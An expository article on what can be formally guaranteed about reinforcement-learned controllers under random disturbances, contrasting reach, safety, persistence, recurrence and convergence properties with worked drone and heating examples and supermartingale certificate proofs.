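# Reaching, remaining, returning and converging: what can be guaranteed about a learned controller under noise

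## The controlled system, its random trajectories and the five properties

A controller is a program or device that repeatedly reads the state of a system and picks an action to steer it. Examples are a thermostat and the software that keeps a car in its lane. The rule a controller uses to pick actions is called its policy. Engineers can write the policy by hand. In reinforcement learning, a computer finds it by trying actions, collecting a numerical reward for each, and adjusting the policy until the rewards are high. Today a learned policy is usually a neural network, a function with so many adjustable numbers that nobody can work out its behaviour by reading them.

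Real systems are also noisy. Wind, worn parts and poor sensors make two runs differ even when the same policy starts from the same place, so a guarantee about the policy has to cover a range of possible histories. Engineers may want a guarantee that the system will reach a target, stay out of danger, reach the target and stay there, keep returning to the target, or converge to a goal. These are different mathematical properties with different proofs, but they sound so similar that it is easy to mistake a proof of one for a proof of another.

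Inspecting the policy's decisions one at a time, apart from the system it controls, cannot show whether any of the five properties holds. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that a policy's actions affect which states it encounters later. Small errors can therefore compound, and a policy that is robust at every step may still lead to a collision after a long run. Testing alone cannot rule out such failures. The analysis must cover the whole trajectory, the infinite sequence of states that the policy and the system produce together.

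### The system and its closed loop

The standard model is a single equation:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)),  t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here x(t) is the state at time step t, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds; u(t) is the action; and w(t) is a random disturbance, drawn afresh at every step from a fixed probability distribution. The dynamics function f maps these three to the next state. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) uses this model and assumes, as is common, that the set of possible states is closed and bounded and that f is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in its inputs changes its output by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

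A heating problem makes the equation concrete. Chakarov, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan, in *Deductive Proofs of Almost Sure Persistence and Recurrence Properties*, consider two adjacent rooms when it is 6 °C outside. The temperature of the first room follows

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + 0.0375 (6 − x₁(t)) + 0.0625 (x₂(t) − x₁(t)) + 0.65 (1 − u₁(t)) + w₁(t).

The terms after x₁(t) are the heat lost outdoors, the heat exchanged with the other room, the heater's contribution and the noise. The second room has a similar equation. The policy is a degree-seven polynomial that maps each room's temperature to a heater setting.

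Now fix a policy π, so that u(t) = π(x(t)), and put it into the equation. The action disappears as a separate variable:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t)).

This equation describes the closed loop. Its right-hand side contains only the present state and fresh noise, so the probabilities for the next state depend on where the system is now and not on how it got there, which makes the process a Markov process. The Markov property can fail, for instance when a gust of wind lasts several steps or when the policy has internal memory. The usual fix is to add the strength of the gust, or the contents of the memory, to the state.

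Properties that involve "ever" or "forever" depend on infinite trajectories, but the closed loop directly gives probabilities only for finite numbers of steps. By the Kolmogorov extension theorem, exactly one probability distribution over infinite trajectories agrees with all of these finite-step probabilities. P_x denotes that distribution when the system starts in state x. The probability of ever reaching a target is the limit, as n grows, of the probability of reaching it within n steps.

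P_x is the probability over the noise when the starting state is fixed at x. Chatterjee and colleagues require their guarantees to hold separately for every x in a set of permitted starting states. This is stricter than a guarantee for a randomly drawn start, which could hold even if the controller did badly from one starting state, as long as it did well from many others.

### Disturbances and sampled actions

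So far all the randomness has come from outside the policy, but a policy can also add its own. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) calls a policy deterministic if it always selects the same action for the same observation, and stochastic if it may select different ones. A stochastic policy thus assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions, from which the controller samples.

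The most common way to randomize a controller's actions is to compute a deterministic action and add noise to it. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, write this as u = μ(x) + ε, where μ is a deterministic policy and ε is noise with mean zero, typically Gaussian, drawn anew at every step. Training needs the noise because a learner that never varies its actions can't find out whether others are better. Some training methods instead add noise to the network's parameters, once at the start of each trajectory. Each trajectory then follows a different deterministic policy, so a guarantee has to hold for practically all the policies that the draw can produce.

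Mathematically, sampled actions need no new theory. The closed loop becomes x(t+1) = f(x(t), μ(x(t)) + ε(t), w(t)), and the pair (w, ε) can be treated as one larger disturbance. In practice, the designer can switch off the action noise ε but not an external disturbance w, such as wind. Montenegro and colleagues describe the common practice of learning a stochastic policy and then deploying its deterministic version, and *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) analyses the same step for problems with constraints. However, the loops with and without ε are different Markov processes, so a property proved for one must be proved separately for the other.

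A loop with randomness can be safer than one without it. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list reasons to keep a policy random, including adversarial environments and the need to break symmetries. For example, if two identical robots meet head-on in a corridor and follow the same deterministic rule, and both step towards the same wall, they will block each other forever. If each tosses a coin to choose a side, they get past with probability one half at every attempt.

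The disturbance w represents only part of the designer's uncertainty. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) distinguishes random disturbances from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce only the latter. A wrong friction coefficient comes from lack of knowledge. Independent noise models it poorly because the error has the same direction at every step. The guarantees below assume that f and the distribution of w are known.

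### Five sets of trajectories

Each property defines the set of infinite trajectories that satisfy it. Most of these sets have short formulas in linear temporal logic, a notation computer scientists developed for specifying what programs should do over time. Two operators are enough here. F means "at some time from now on", and G means "at every time from now on". In the table, T is a target set, S is a safe set, and A is a goal, which may be a single point or a region.

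| Property | What the trajectory does | Condition on the states | Notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | enters T at least once | for some t, x(t) is in T | F T |
| Remain | is in S from the start and forever | for all t, x(t) is in S | G S |
| Reach-and-remain | is always in T from some time on | for some n, x(t) is in T for all t ≥ n | FG T |
| Recurrence | visits T infinitely often | for every n, x(t) is in T for some t ≥ n | GF T |
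| Asymptotic approach | comes arbitrarily close to A and stays close | d(x(t), A) → 0 as t → ∞ | FG (d ≤ δ) for every δ > 0 |

Under FG T, the trajectory leaves T at most finitely often and eventually stays inside it forever. GF T is a weaker requirement because it allows the trajectory to leave T infinitely often, as long as it returns each time.

The heating problem illustrates the difference. The comfortable range is 17 to 22 °C in the first room and 16 to 23 °C in the second. With noise spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01 degrees, Chakarov and colleagues prove that with probability one the temperatures eventually enter this range and stay in it forever. With the same policy but larger, normally distributed noise, that is no longer true. They can still prove recurrence, meaning that with probability one the temperatures return infinitely often to a region of 16.9 to 19.6 °C in one room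 and 17.3 to 20.2 °C in the other.

The definition of asymptotic approach comes from *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021). In it, d(x, A) is the distance from x to the nearest part of A (strictly, the infimum over A), and A must be closed under the dynamics, so that no disturbance can carry the system out once it is inside. The limit requires a separate reach-and-remain condition for each tolerance δ, however small, and no single formula about a fixed region captures it. A trajectory can satisfy all of these conditions without ever touching A.

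Names for these properties vary between fields, which helps to explain the confusions. Reach-and-remain is also called persistence or co-Büchi, and recurrence is also called Büchi. "Stability" is the most confusing term. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) it means "eventually always", the FG property, whereas Lechner and colleagues use it for convergence in the limit. Readers therefore have to check which meaning a "stability guarantee" uses.

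### With probability one, or with probability p

A property holds almost surely when the set of trajectories that have it has probability one. Exceptions may exist, but their total probability is zero. For example, the two coin-tossing robots are still stuck after n attempts with probability 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so they almost surely get past each other. An endless run of unlucky tosses is possible but has probability zero. An event that happens almost surely need not happen by any fixed time, and the average time it takes can be infinite.

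A guarantee that a property holds with probability one is qualitative. A quantitative guarantee states that the property holds with probability at least p, say 0.99. The probability applies to whole trajectories, not to individual time steps. "Remains in the safe set with probability 0.99" means that at least 99 in 100 trajectories never leave the set. A system that leaves with probability 0.01 at every step is much less safe, since almost none of its trajectories stay inside forever.

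Temporal logic formulas belong to a broad class of requirements on infinite trajectories, the ω-regular properties, which includes reach, remain, reach-and-remain, recurrence and many combinations of them. The method introduced below was extended to the whole class only recently, and at first it could only prove that a property holds with probability one. Quantitative versions, which can prove that a property holds with at least some probability below one, already existed for reaching, for staying safe, and for reaching while staying safe. Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025) presented the first quantitative version for the whole class in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*.

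### Why a high average reward proves none of the five

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the expected total reward, often with a discount factor γ below one that makes later rewards count for less. This expectation is an average over all trajectories, and very different sets of trajectories can have the same average.

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot with probability 0.01 on each trip. The safe route takes 20 steps and avoids the crowd. The direct route earns more per trip on average, 0.99 × 90 ≈ 89 points compared with 80, but a robot that always takes it will almost surely be destroyed eventually. It survives n trips with probability 0.99ⁿ,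 which is 37 per cent for a hundred trips and about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand.

None of the five properties holds almost surely for this robot. It reaches its first customer with probability 0.99, so even "reach" fails. The probability is zero that it stays intact forever, that it is intact from some trip onwards, or that it delivers infinitely often. Convergence fails too, because a robot wrecked in a crowd gets no closer to a goal elsewhere.

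Even with discounting, maximising the average reward can favour the route that eventually destroys the robot. If γ = 0.9 per trip and a trip that ends in destruction earns nothing, the direct route is worth 89.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 817 points and the safe route 80 / (1 − 0.9) = 800, so a perfect optimiser picks the direct route. With γ = 0.95, it picks the safe route, which is worth 1,600 points against about 1,497 for the direct route, although the robot's chance of surviving the crowd has not changed.

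Even when a policy is rewarded directly for being in the target, its average reward does not determine the probability of recurrence or of reach-and-remain. Suppose that a policy gets one point for each step spent in the target, and averages 0.99 points per step. Every trajectory might leave the target for one step in each hundred, forever, in which case recurrence has probability one and reach-and-remain has probability zero. Or 99 per cent of trajectories might enter at once and never leave, while the rest fall into a trap elsewhere, in which case both properties have probability 0.99.

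Better-designed rewards close part of the gap. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* starts from the known result that no general translation turns such objectives into discounted rewards whose best policies are also best for the objective, because discounting cannot capture reachability or safety. Long-run average rewards also fail if each reward depends only on the current transition. For example, suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. A single visit does not change an infinite average, so a car that never visits scores as well as one that visits once. For finite systems, a translation into average rewards always exists if the reward may depend on a finite memory of what has happened.

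Even that statement covers only optimal policies, and the policy that training has reached when it stops may not be optimal. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) note in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that methods of this family give no formal guarantee that a trained policy meets its specification with any given probability, except possibly when there are finitely many states and actions. The guarantee has to come from a separate argument about the trained policy.

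### Certificates, drift and a gambler's fortune

We cannot inspect infinitely many trajectories, each infinitely long. A certificate lets us check single states instead. It is a function V that assigns a number to every state, together with conditions that we can check at each state by looking one step ahead. If the conditions hold at every state where they are required, a theorem guarantees the property for whole trajectories. In a system without noise, V is modeled on energy. A marble that loses energy at every moment as it rolls in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and we can know this without tracing its path.

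Noise spoils the simple version, since a gust can push V up however good the policy is. The conditions therefore concern the expected change over one step, the drift:

DV(x) = E[V(f(x, π(x), w))] − V(x),

where E is the average over the disturbance w (and over the sampled action, if the policy is stochastic). Negative drift at x means that V falls on average from there, though it may rise on any particular occasion.

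A gambler's fortune is the standard way to picture this. Let M(t) be the fortune after t rounds. Someone who stakes 1 unit on red at a roulette wheel with 18 red pockets out of 37 has a drift of 18/37 − 19/37 = −1/37 per spin. On a fair coin the drift is zero. A process is a supermartingale if, whatever has happened so far, its expected next value is no higher than its present one:

E[M(t+1) given the history up to t] ≤ M(t).

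Despite the prefix "super", a supermartingale tends to fall or stay level. According to *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022), every nonnegative supermartingale is the wealth of a player in some betting game, and every legal strategy in such a game produces a nonnegative supermartingale. So if V is nonnegative and its drift is nowhere positive, the values V(x(0)), V(x(1)), … along a trajectory behave like the fortune of a gambler who has no advantage and cannot borrow.

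Two theorems about such fortunes carry most of what follows.

**Convergence theorem.** A nonnegative supermartingale converges almost surely to a finite limit.

The fortune cannot swing between 10 and 20 forever. If it did, an onlooker who bought shares in it at 10 and sold them at 20 would profit on average from a game that offers no profit. The fortune must be nonnegative for this to hold. If a gambler with unlimited credit bets 1 unit on each toss of a fair coin, the fortune keeps rising and falling forever. Without credit, the same gambler goes broke almost surely if the house never runs out of money, even though the expected fortune after any fixed number of tosses equals the starting sum.

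The limit need not be zero, and it can be random. Chakarov and colleagues describe a number between 0 and 1 that at each step changes from y to either y² or 2y − y², with equal probability. From 0.3 it moves to 0.09 or 0.51, whose mean is 0.3, so the drift is zero. The number almost surely converges to 0 or 1. If it starts at 0.3, it converges to 1 with probability 0.3 and to 0 otherwise. A useful certificate therefore needs conditions beyond the convergence of V, so that the limit implies something about the system.

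**Maximal inequality.** If M is a nonnegative supermartingale with starting value M(0), the probability that it ever reaches a level L > 0 is at most M(0)/L.

This is also known as Ville's inequality. *The extended Ville's inequality for nonintegrable nonnegative supermartingales* (2023) gives the example that nobody can double their wealth in a fair market with probability above one half. Similarly, a gambler who starts with 10 units has a probability of at most 1/10 of ever reaching 100, and betting single units on a fair coin until the fortune hits 0 or 100 attains that bound exactly. The inequality covers infinitely many time steps together, which a separate bound for each step would not. According to Abate, proofs of safety typically rest on the maximal inequality, while proofs of reaching, recurrence and reach-and-remain typically rest on convergence.

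Neither theorem gives a way to find V, and a poor choice can hide a property that holds. Baumann and colleagues discuss a game in which a player starts with 100 units and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin, gaining 50 per cent on heads and losing 40 per cent on tails. The expected fortune grows by 5 per cent a round, to about 13,000 units after a hundred rounds, but the median fortune is then about half a unit, and almost every player drifts towards zero. If V is the fortune itself, its drift is positive and neither theorem applies. If V is the fourth root of the fortune, each round multiplies it by 1.107 or 0.880, so its expected value falls by about 0.7 per cent a round. This V is a nonnegative supermartingale, so it converges. Its mean shrinks to zero, so its limit must be zero, and the player is almost surely ruined in the long run.

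## How the properties differ on one simple system

One number is enough to separate the five properties. Suppose that a drone is x metres from its landing mark along a straight line. Its policy removes half of the error at every step, while the wind adds a disturbance w:

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + w(t),  x(0) = 10.

The target T is the set of states with |x| ≤ 0.3. In still air, the drone's distance from 0 halves at every step, so the drone enters T at step 6, when it is 0.16 metres away, and then converges to 0.

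### Three kinds of noise, and a drone without brakes

Applying the equation repeatedly gives

x(t) = 10/2ᵗ + w(t−1) + w(t−2)/2 + … + w(0)/2ᵗ⁻¹,

so old gusts fade at the same rate as the starting distance.

Suppose first that w is uniform on [−0.1, 0.1]. The gusts then contribute less than 0.2 in total, so x(t) is at most 0.2 + 9.8/2ᵗ. This bound is 0.35 at step 6 and 0.28 at step 7, so the drone is in T by step 7 for any sequence of gusts, and favorable gusts can bring it there at step 5. It cannot then leave, because from any state in T the next distance is at most 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.25. Reach-and-remain therefore holds on every trajectory, not just with probability 1. Convergence to 0 fails, because it would require w(t) = x(t+1) − 0.5x(t) to converge to 0 as well, and half of all gusts are stronger than 0.05.

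Now let w be Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Halving x divides its variance by four and each gust adds 0.01, so the long-run variance v solves v = 0.25v + 0.01. This gives v = 0.0133 and a standard deviation of 0.115. The edge of T is 2.6 standard deviations from 0, and a Gaussian variable lies farther out than that with probability 0.0094, so in the long run the drone spends about 0.9 per cent of its steps outside T.

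The drone keeps leaving T. Even from x = 0, where it is least likely to leave, a gust pushes it out in one step with probability 0.0027. The chance that it stays in T for the next 1,000 steps is therefore at most 0.9973¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 7 per cent, and the chance that it stays forever is zero. It also keeps returning, because from any position the probability of being in T after n steps tends to 0.99 as n grows.

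The heating problem changed from reach-and-remain to recurrence in the same way. The strongest possible gust, however rare, determines which property holds. If the noise is uniformly distributed over [−b, b], the state can go up to 2b from 0 in the long run. For b ≤ 0.15, the drone almost surely ends up in T and stays there forever. For b = 0.151, a long enough run of strong gusts in one direction carries it out of T, and such runs almost surely keep occurring.

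Some noise weakens as the system nears its goal. A distance sensor whose error is a percentage of the distance can produce

x(t+1) = (0.5 + w(t)) x(t),

again with w uniform on [−0.1, 0.1]. Each step multiplies the distance by something between 0.4 and 0.6. After t steps the distance is between 10 × 0.4ᵗ and 10 × 0.6ᵗ, so the drone enters T at some step from 4 to 7 and stays there. Both bounds tend to 0 and neither ever equals 0. The drone converges to the mark without touching it.

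Proportional noise can be unbounded and still let a system eventually stay in a region forever. Chakarov and colleagues study x(t+1) = 0.1(1 + w(t)) x(t), where w is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. From every state except 0, a large enough w would move the system out of the region |x| ≤ 0.1, yet they prove that the system almost surely stays there forever from some time on. The average of x² falls to 2 per cent of its value at every step, and the closer the state is to 0, the less likely w is to be large enough to move it out. With ordinary Gaussian noise, by contrast, the probability of leaving T never drops below 0.0027.

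Finally, suppose the drone cannot brake and obeys x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5 + w(t), with w uniform on [−0.1, 0.1]. It moves 0.4 to 0.6 metres per step. Since T is 0.6 metres wide, the drone cannot jump over it. It enters T at some step from 17 to 25, stays for one or two steps, then leaves and never returns.

The table gives the probability of each property when the drone starts at x = 10.

| System | Reach T | Remain in T | Reach-and-remain in T | Recurrence of T | Approach to 0 |
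|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gaussian noise | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Proportional noise | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No brakes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A test that stopped each flight on arrival would give all four systems a perfect score.

### Which property implies which

For a single set T, four of the properties form a chain:

remain ⇒ reach-and-remain ⇒ recurrence ⇒ reach.

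A trajectory that is in T at every step satisfies reach-and-remain with n = 0. If a trajectory is in T at every step from some step n on, it visits T infinitely often, because infinitely many steps follow n. A trajectory that visits T infinitely often visits it at least once.

These implications hold for each trajectory, so each property is at least as probable as any property that implies it. For example, a proof of reach-and-remain with probability 0.99 also proves recurrence with probability at least 0.99.

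The table shows that none of the implications holds in reverse. With uniform noise, the drone starts outside T, reaches it and remains there. With Gaussian noise, it keeps returning to T but never settles there. Without brakes, it reaches T, then leaves and does not return.

Asymptotic approach is not part of the chain. Let A be a closed set, so that a state at distance zero from A belongs to A. Approaching A amounts to reach-and-remain within every distance δ > 0 of A. A proof typically fixes δ and shows that the trajectory eventually stays within δ of A with probability one. Proving this for each δ is enough to show that the trajectory approaches A with probability one, so the order of "for every δ" and "almost surely" does not matter. The exceptional trajectories may differ from one δ to the next, but only the values 1, 1/2, 1/3, … need to be checked, and a countable union of sets of probability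 zero has probability zero.

Approaching A does not imply reaching A, since under proportional noise the drone approaches the set {0} but never reaches it. Reaching A does not imply approaching it either, since the drone without brakes reaches T and then moves farther and farther away. Reaching A and remaining there does imply approaching A, because the distance to A is eventually zero. Approaching a point also implies reach-and-remain for any region that contains a margin around that point, which is why the drone under proportional noise settles in T.

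*Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) uses "stability" for almost-sure asymptotic approach and states that, for a set the system cannot leave, this is equivalent to reaching the set almost surely. Reaching such a set almost surely does imply approaching it almost surely, but the converse does not always hold. The proportional-noise drone could not leave {0} if it were there, and it approaches {0} on every trajectory, but its probability of reaching {0} is zero. The paper's theorems still hold, because the proofs first show that the system enters the set and then conclude that the distance tends to zero.

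### When reaching from everywhere means returning forever

Reach implies recurrence when the closed loop reaches T almost surely from every state, including those it may enter after leaving T. After its first visit to T, the loop takes one more step. By the Markov property, what happens next depends only on the state it is now in, so it almost surely visits T again. Repeating the argument gives a third visit, a fourth and so on. Each visit has probability one, and so does the whole infinite sequence of visits.

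The words "from every state" matter because a proof of reach that covers only the permitted starting states does not guarantee a second visit. The drone without brakes reaches T almost surely from every state above T, but once it has passed T, the probability that it reaches T again is zero.

The argument needs only a fixed positive probability, not probability one. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) builds on Orey's theorem, a classical result. Suppose that from every state in a set A, the probability of later visiting a set B is at least some fixed c > 0. Then almost every trajectory that visits A infinitely often also visits B infinitely often, because it gets infinitely many chances to reach B, each with probability at least c.

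In the Gaussian case, applying the theorem twice shows that the drone almost surely visits the target T infinitely often and leaves it infinitely often. We first take A to be the whole line and B to be T. The drone is always in A, and from every state it later visits T with probability at least 0.99, so the theorem gives infinitely many visits. We then take A to be T and B to be everything outside it. From every state in T, the drone leaves at the next step with probability at least 0.0027, so infinitely many visits to T imply infinitely many exits.

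The constant c must be the same for all states. Abate and Ichtchenko illustrate why with a casino that lends money. A gambler starts with $1 and bets $1 on each toss of a fair coin. Once the gambler's wealth is negative, the casino lends the stakes, but the gambler wins each toss with probability only (1 − ε)/2. From a debt of k dollars, the gambler becomes solvent again with probability ((1 − ε)/(1 + ε))ᵏ. For ε = 0.1, this is 0.82 at a debt of $1 and 0.13 at a debt of $10. The probability is positive in every state, but it shrinks towards zero as the debt grows, so no single c works. A solvent gambler almost surely falls into debt and has an 18 per cent chance of never recovering each time, so the gambler almost surely ends up in debt forever.

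For such a process, the probability of ever returning to a given set, recomputed from the current state as the process runs, almost surely converges to 1 on trajectories that return infinitely often and to 0 on the rest. This is a standard result that Abate and Ichtchenko use.

### Deleting the beginning of a trajectory

A property of infinite trajectories is shift-invariant if removing any finite number of initial states never changes whether a trajectory has it. *Strategy Complexity of Büchi and Transience Objectives in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2024) gives this definition and notes that recurrence satisfies it. Abate and Ichtchenko prove that visiting a set only finitely often is also shift-invariant, which covers reach-and-remain if that set is the complement of T. Asymptotic approach is shift-invariant too, because the limit of a sequence does not depend on its initial terms.

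Removing states from the start of a trajectory can make it stop satisfying reach, but adding states there cannot. Without its first 30 states, for example, the trajectory of the drone without brakes never enters T. The reverse is true of remain. A trajectory that is always in S is still always in S after its first states are removed, but no longer is if a single unsafe state is added at the front. The uniform-noise drone fails to remain in T only because of its first few states.

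This difference also shows up in the probabilities. If L is a shift-invariant property, P_x(L) equals the average of P_y(L) over the possible next states y, so the probability of L is a martingale along a trajectory. For reach, the equality can fail inside the target. At x = 0, the drone without brakes has reached T, so the probability of reach is 1. One step later it is past T, and the probability computed from its new state is 0 because the earlier visit to T no longer counts. A statement about reaching or remaining must therefore specify its starting time.

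### How much of a trajectory it takes to decide

A trajectory can be written as an infinite string of digits, with a 1 for each step at which the state is in T and a 0 otherwise. Reach means that the string contains a 1. Whenever it does, some finite beginning of the string is enough to prove it, and a set of strings with this property is called open. Remain means that the string contains no 0. A finite beginning can disprove this but never prove it, and a set of this kind is called closed.

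The Borel hierarchy classifies sets by how many rounds of countable unions and intersections it takes to build them from open and closed sets, which form its first level. As *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) explains, reach-and-remain and recurrence are on the second level:

- Reach-and-remain is the union, over all n, of the closed sets "only 1s from step n on".
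- Recurrence is the intersection, over all n, of the open sets "a 1 at step n or later".

Asymptotic approach has to be defined using the actual distances instead of the digits. It is the intersection, over δ = 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, of the sets "eventually always within δ". Each of these sets is on the second level, so approach is on the third.

Describing these properties differently cannot lower their levels. Banks, Harcharras and Lecomte (2023) prove this in *Descriptive properties of the type of an irrational number* for the set of strings with finitely many 1s, which is reach-and-remain with the digits swapped. Any finite beginning can continue into a string that eventually settles and also into one that never does. No finite beginning therefore decides the question, which rules out the first level. It also follows that the settling strings and the others are both dense. By Baire's theorem,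 two dense sets that are countable intersections of open sets must overlap. Recurrence is such an intersection and cannot overlap its complement, so its complement cannot be one too. Reach-and-remain and recurrence are therefore different in kind.

Banks and colleagues also prove that the set of positive integer sequences that tend to infinity is on the third level of the Borel hierarchy and no lower. The same is true of approach, because distances 1/β(t) tend to zero exactly when the integers β(t) tend to infinity. In Manna and Pnueli's *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, the classification behind the F and G formulas coincides with the two lower levels. Approach lies above them, so no single formula of this kind can express it.

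Ansaripour and colleagues cite the gap between the first two levels to explain why methods for proving reach are not enough for reach-and-remain. The gap is a fair guide to what a general method must handle, but because the levels rank sets of trajectories, they don't show how hard a property is to prove for a particular system. For the uniform-noise drone, proving reach-and-remain takes two lines of arithmetic.

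### Finite systems: only the possible transitions count

If the closed loop has finitely many states, questions about what happens almost surely become questions about a graph. The graph has a node for each state and an arrow for each transition with positive probability. A strongly connected component is a maximal set of states that can all reach one another along the arrows. It is a bottom component if no arrow leads out of it. Katoen's 2018 lecture slides, *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, prove that a finite Markov chain almost surely enters a bottom component and then visits every state in that component infinitely often.

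The chain eventually enters a bottom component with probability 1. Let N be the number of states and p the smallest positive transition probability. From any state, some path of at most N steps leads into a bottom component, and the chain follows it with probability at least pᴺ. The probability of still being outside after k blocks of N steps is therefore at most (1 − pᴺ)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows. By the same reasoning, once inside, the chain keeps visiting every state in that component.

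Katoen derives exact tests for reach, recurrence and reach-and-remain, and tests for the other two properties are easy to derive. "Reachable" below means that a path of arrows leads there from the starting state.

| Property | Holds almost surely exactly when |
|---|---|
| Reach T | no path that avoids T leads to a state from which T is unreachable |
| Remain in S | no state outside S is reachable |
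| Reach-and-remain in T | every reachable bottom component lies entirely in T |
| Recurrence of T | every reachable bottom component contains a state of T |
| Approach to A | the same as reach-and-remain in A |

The last row holds because a finite system has only finitely many distances to A. A trajectory that gets closer to A than the smallest positive distance must be in A.

A coarse model of the drone has the states *far*, *target*, *near* and *broken*. At first, *far* leads to *target*, and *target* leads only to itself. The only bottom component is {*target*}, so reach-and-remain holds. Suppose wind then pushes the drone from *target* to *near* with probability 0.01 per step, and the drone always returns from *near* to *target*. The bottom component becomes {*target*, *near*}, so reach-and-remain fails and only recurrence holds. The result would be the same if the probability were one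 in a billion.

Next, suppose the drone crashes with probability one in a million each time it is in *near*, and never leaves *broken*. The only bottom component is now {*broken*}. The probability of recurrence drops from one to zero, although the average time until the crash is about 100 million steps, or three years at one step per second. For a drone with a working life of a few weeks, the size of the crash probability matters much more than which transitions are possible.

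Ignoring the sizes of the probabilities helps when nobody knows them. *Almost-certain eventualities and abstract probabilities in the quantitative temporal logic qTL* (McIver and Morgan, 2002) credits Moshe Vardi with showing that almost-sure properties in linear temporal logic depend only on "abstract" probabilities, which are known only to stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. An engineer can therefore get every number in a finite model wrong and still get the right almost-sure answer, as long as the model has exactly the right transitions.

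A drone whose position is a real number has infinitely many states, and in infinite systems the graph alone can give the wrong answer. Part of the graph approach still works. *Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems via Finite Parity Games* (2021) divides a continuous state space into finitely many cells and uses only the support of the noise, roughly the set of values it can take, not their probabilities. The method finds states from which a controller can enforce a requirement almost surely. It computes an under-approximation, so it may miss some of these states.

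## Reaching a target with probability one

In a system with infinitely many states, the graph of possible transitions no longer settles whether the system reaches a target T, so a proof needs a certificate. The usual one is a ranking supermartingale, a function V of the state that satisfies two conditions for some fixed number ε > 0:

1. V(x) ≥ 0 at every state x.
2. At every state x outside T, the expected value of V one step later is at most V(x) − ε.

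V is never negative, and it decreases by at least ε in expectation at each step outside T, so the system reaches T with probability one.

The drones show why both conditions matter. After the drone without brakes flies past T, V(x) = x falls by 0.5 per step on average, but the drone never comes back. This V meets the second condition there but violates the first because it becomes negative. Under proportional noise, V(x) = |x| is nonnegative and halves on average at every step. If the target is the single point 0, V falls on average everywhere outside it, but the decrease shrinks toward zero as the drone gets closer. No fixed ε therefore satisfies the second condition, and the drone never reaches 0.

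### Why the conditions force arrival

Let τ be the first time step at which the system is in T, with τ = ∞ if it never arrives. Lechner and colleagues follow the value of V along the trajectory and hold it constant from τ onward. Let M(t) be the resulting process. The proof has four steps.

1. At time j, M falls by at least ε on average if the system is still outside T, and otherwise stays the same. Averaged over all trajectories, it therefore falls by at least ε · P(τ > j).
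2. Adding up the first n steps gives E[M(n)] ≤ V(x₀) − ε · [P(τ > 0) + P(τ > 1) + … + P(τ > n−1)].
3. M(n) is never negative, so the sum in brackets is at most V(x₀)/ε, however large n is.
4. An infinite sum of nonnegative terms can stay below a fixed bound only if the terms tend to zero. So P(τ > j) tends to zero, and the probability of never arriving is zero.

The sum in step 3 is also the expected arrival time, since each trajectory counts once for every time step before its arrival. Hence

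E[τ] ≤ V(x₀)/ε.

If V(x₀) = 12 and ε = 0.1, the system needs at most 120 steps on average to reach the target. This bound is the ratio V(x₀)/ε, so it doesn't depend on the scale of V: multiplying V by ten also multiplies ε by ten.

An average of 120 steps still allows some very late arrivals. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be far above its mean, gives

P(τ ≥ t) ≤ V(x₀)/(εt).

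A much stronger bound holds if V never changes by more than some c in one step. Let Y(t) = M(t) + ε · min(t, τ), which adds back the loss that the second condition guarantees. Y is still a supermartingale, and it changes by at most c + ε per step. If the system has not arrived before time t, Y(t) is at least εt, so Y has risen by at least εt − V(x₀). Azuma's inequality bounds the probability that a supermartingale with bounded steps rises that far. For t > V(x₀)/ε it gives

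P(τ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−(εt − V(x₀))² / (2t(c + ε)²)).

With V(x₀) = 12, ε = 0.1 and c = 1, the two bounds on the probability of arriving at time t or later are:

| t | Markov bound | Exponential bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 1,200 | 0.10 | 0.018 |
| 2,400 | 0.05 | 0.00013 |
| 12,000 | 0.01 | 8 × 10⁻²² |

The exponential bound is better after about 610 steps. Lechner and colleagues define c as the greatest distance the state can move in one step, but their proof needs a limit on the change in V. If V is Lipschitz with constant L, multiplying c by L gives such a limit.

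The choice of V determines how tight these bounds are. For example, the drone with Gaussian noise starts 10 metres from its mark and enters T after about six steps. With V(x) = |x|, the expected decrease in V per step is smallest at the edge of T, where it is only 0.07, so the bound on the average time is 10/0.07, or about 142 steps. With V(x) = ln(1 + 10|x|), the smallest expected decrease is 0.19 and V(10) is 4.6, so the bound is 24 steps.

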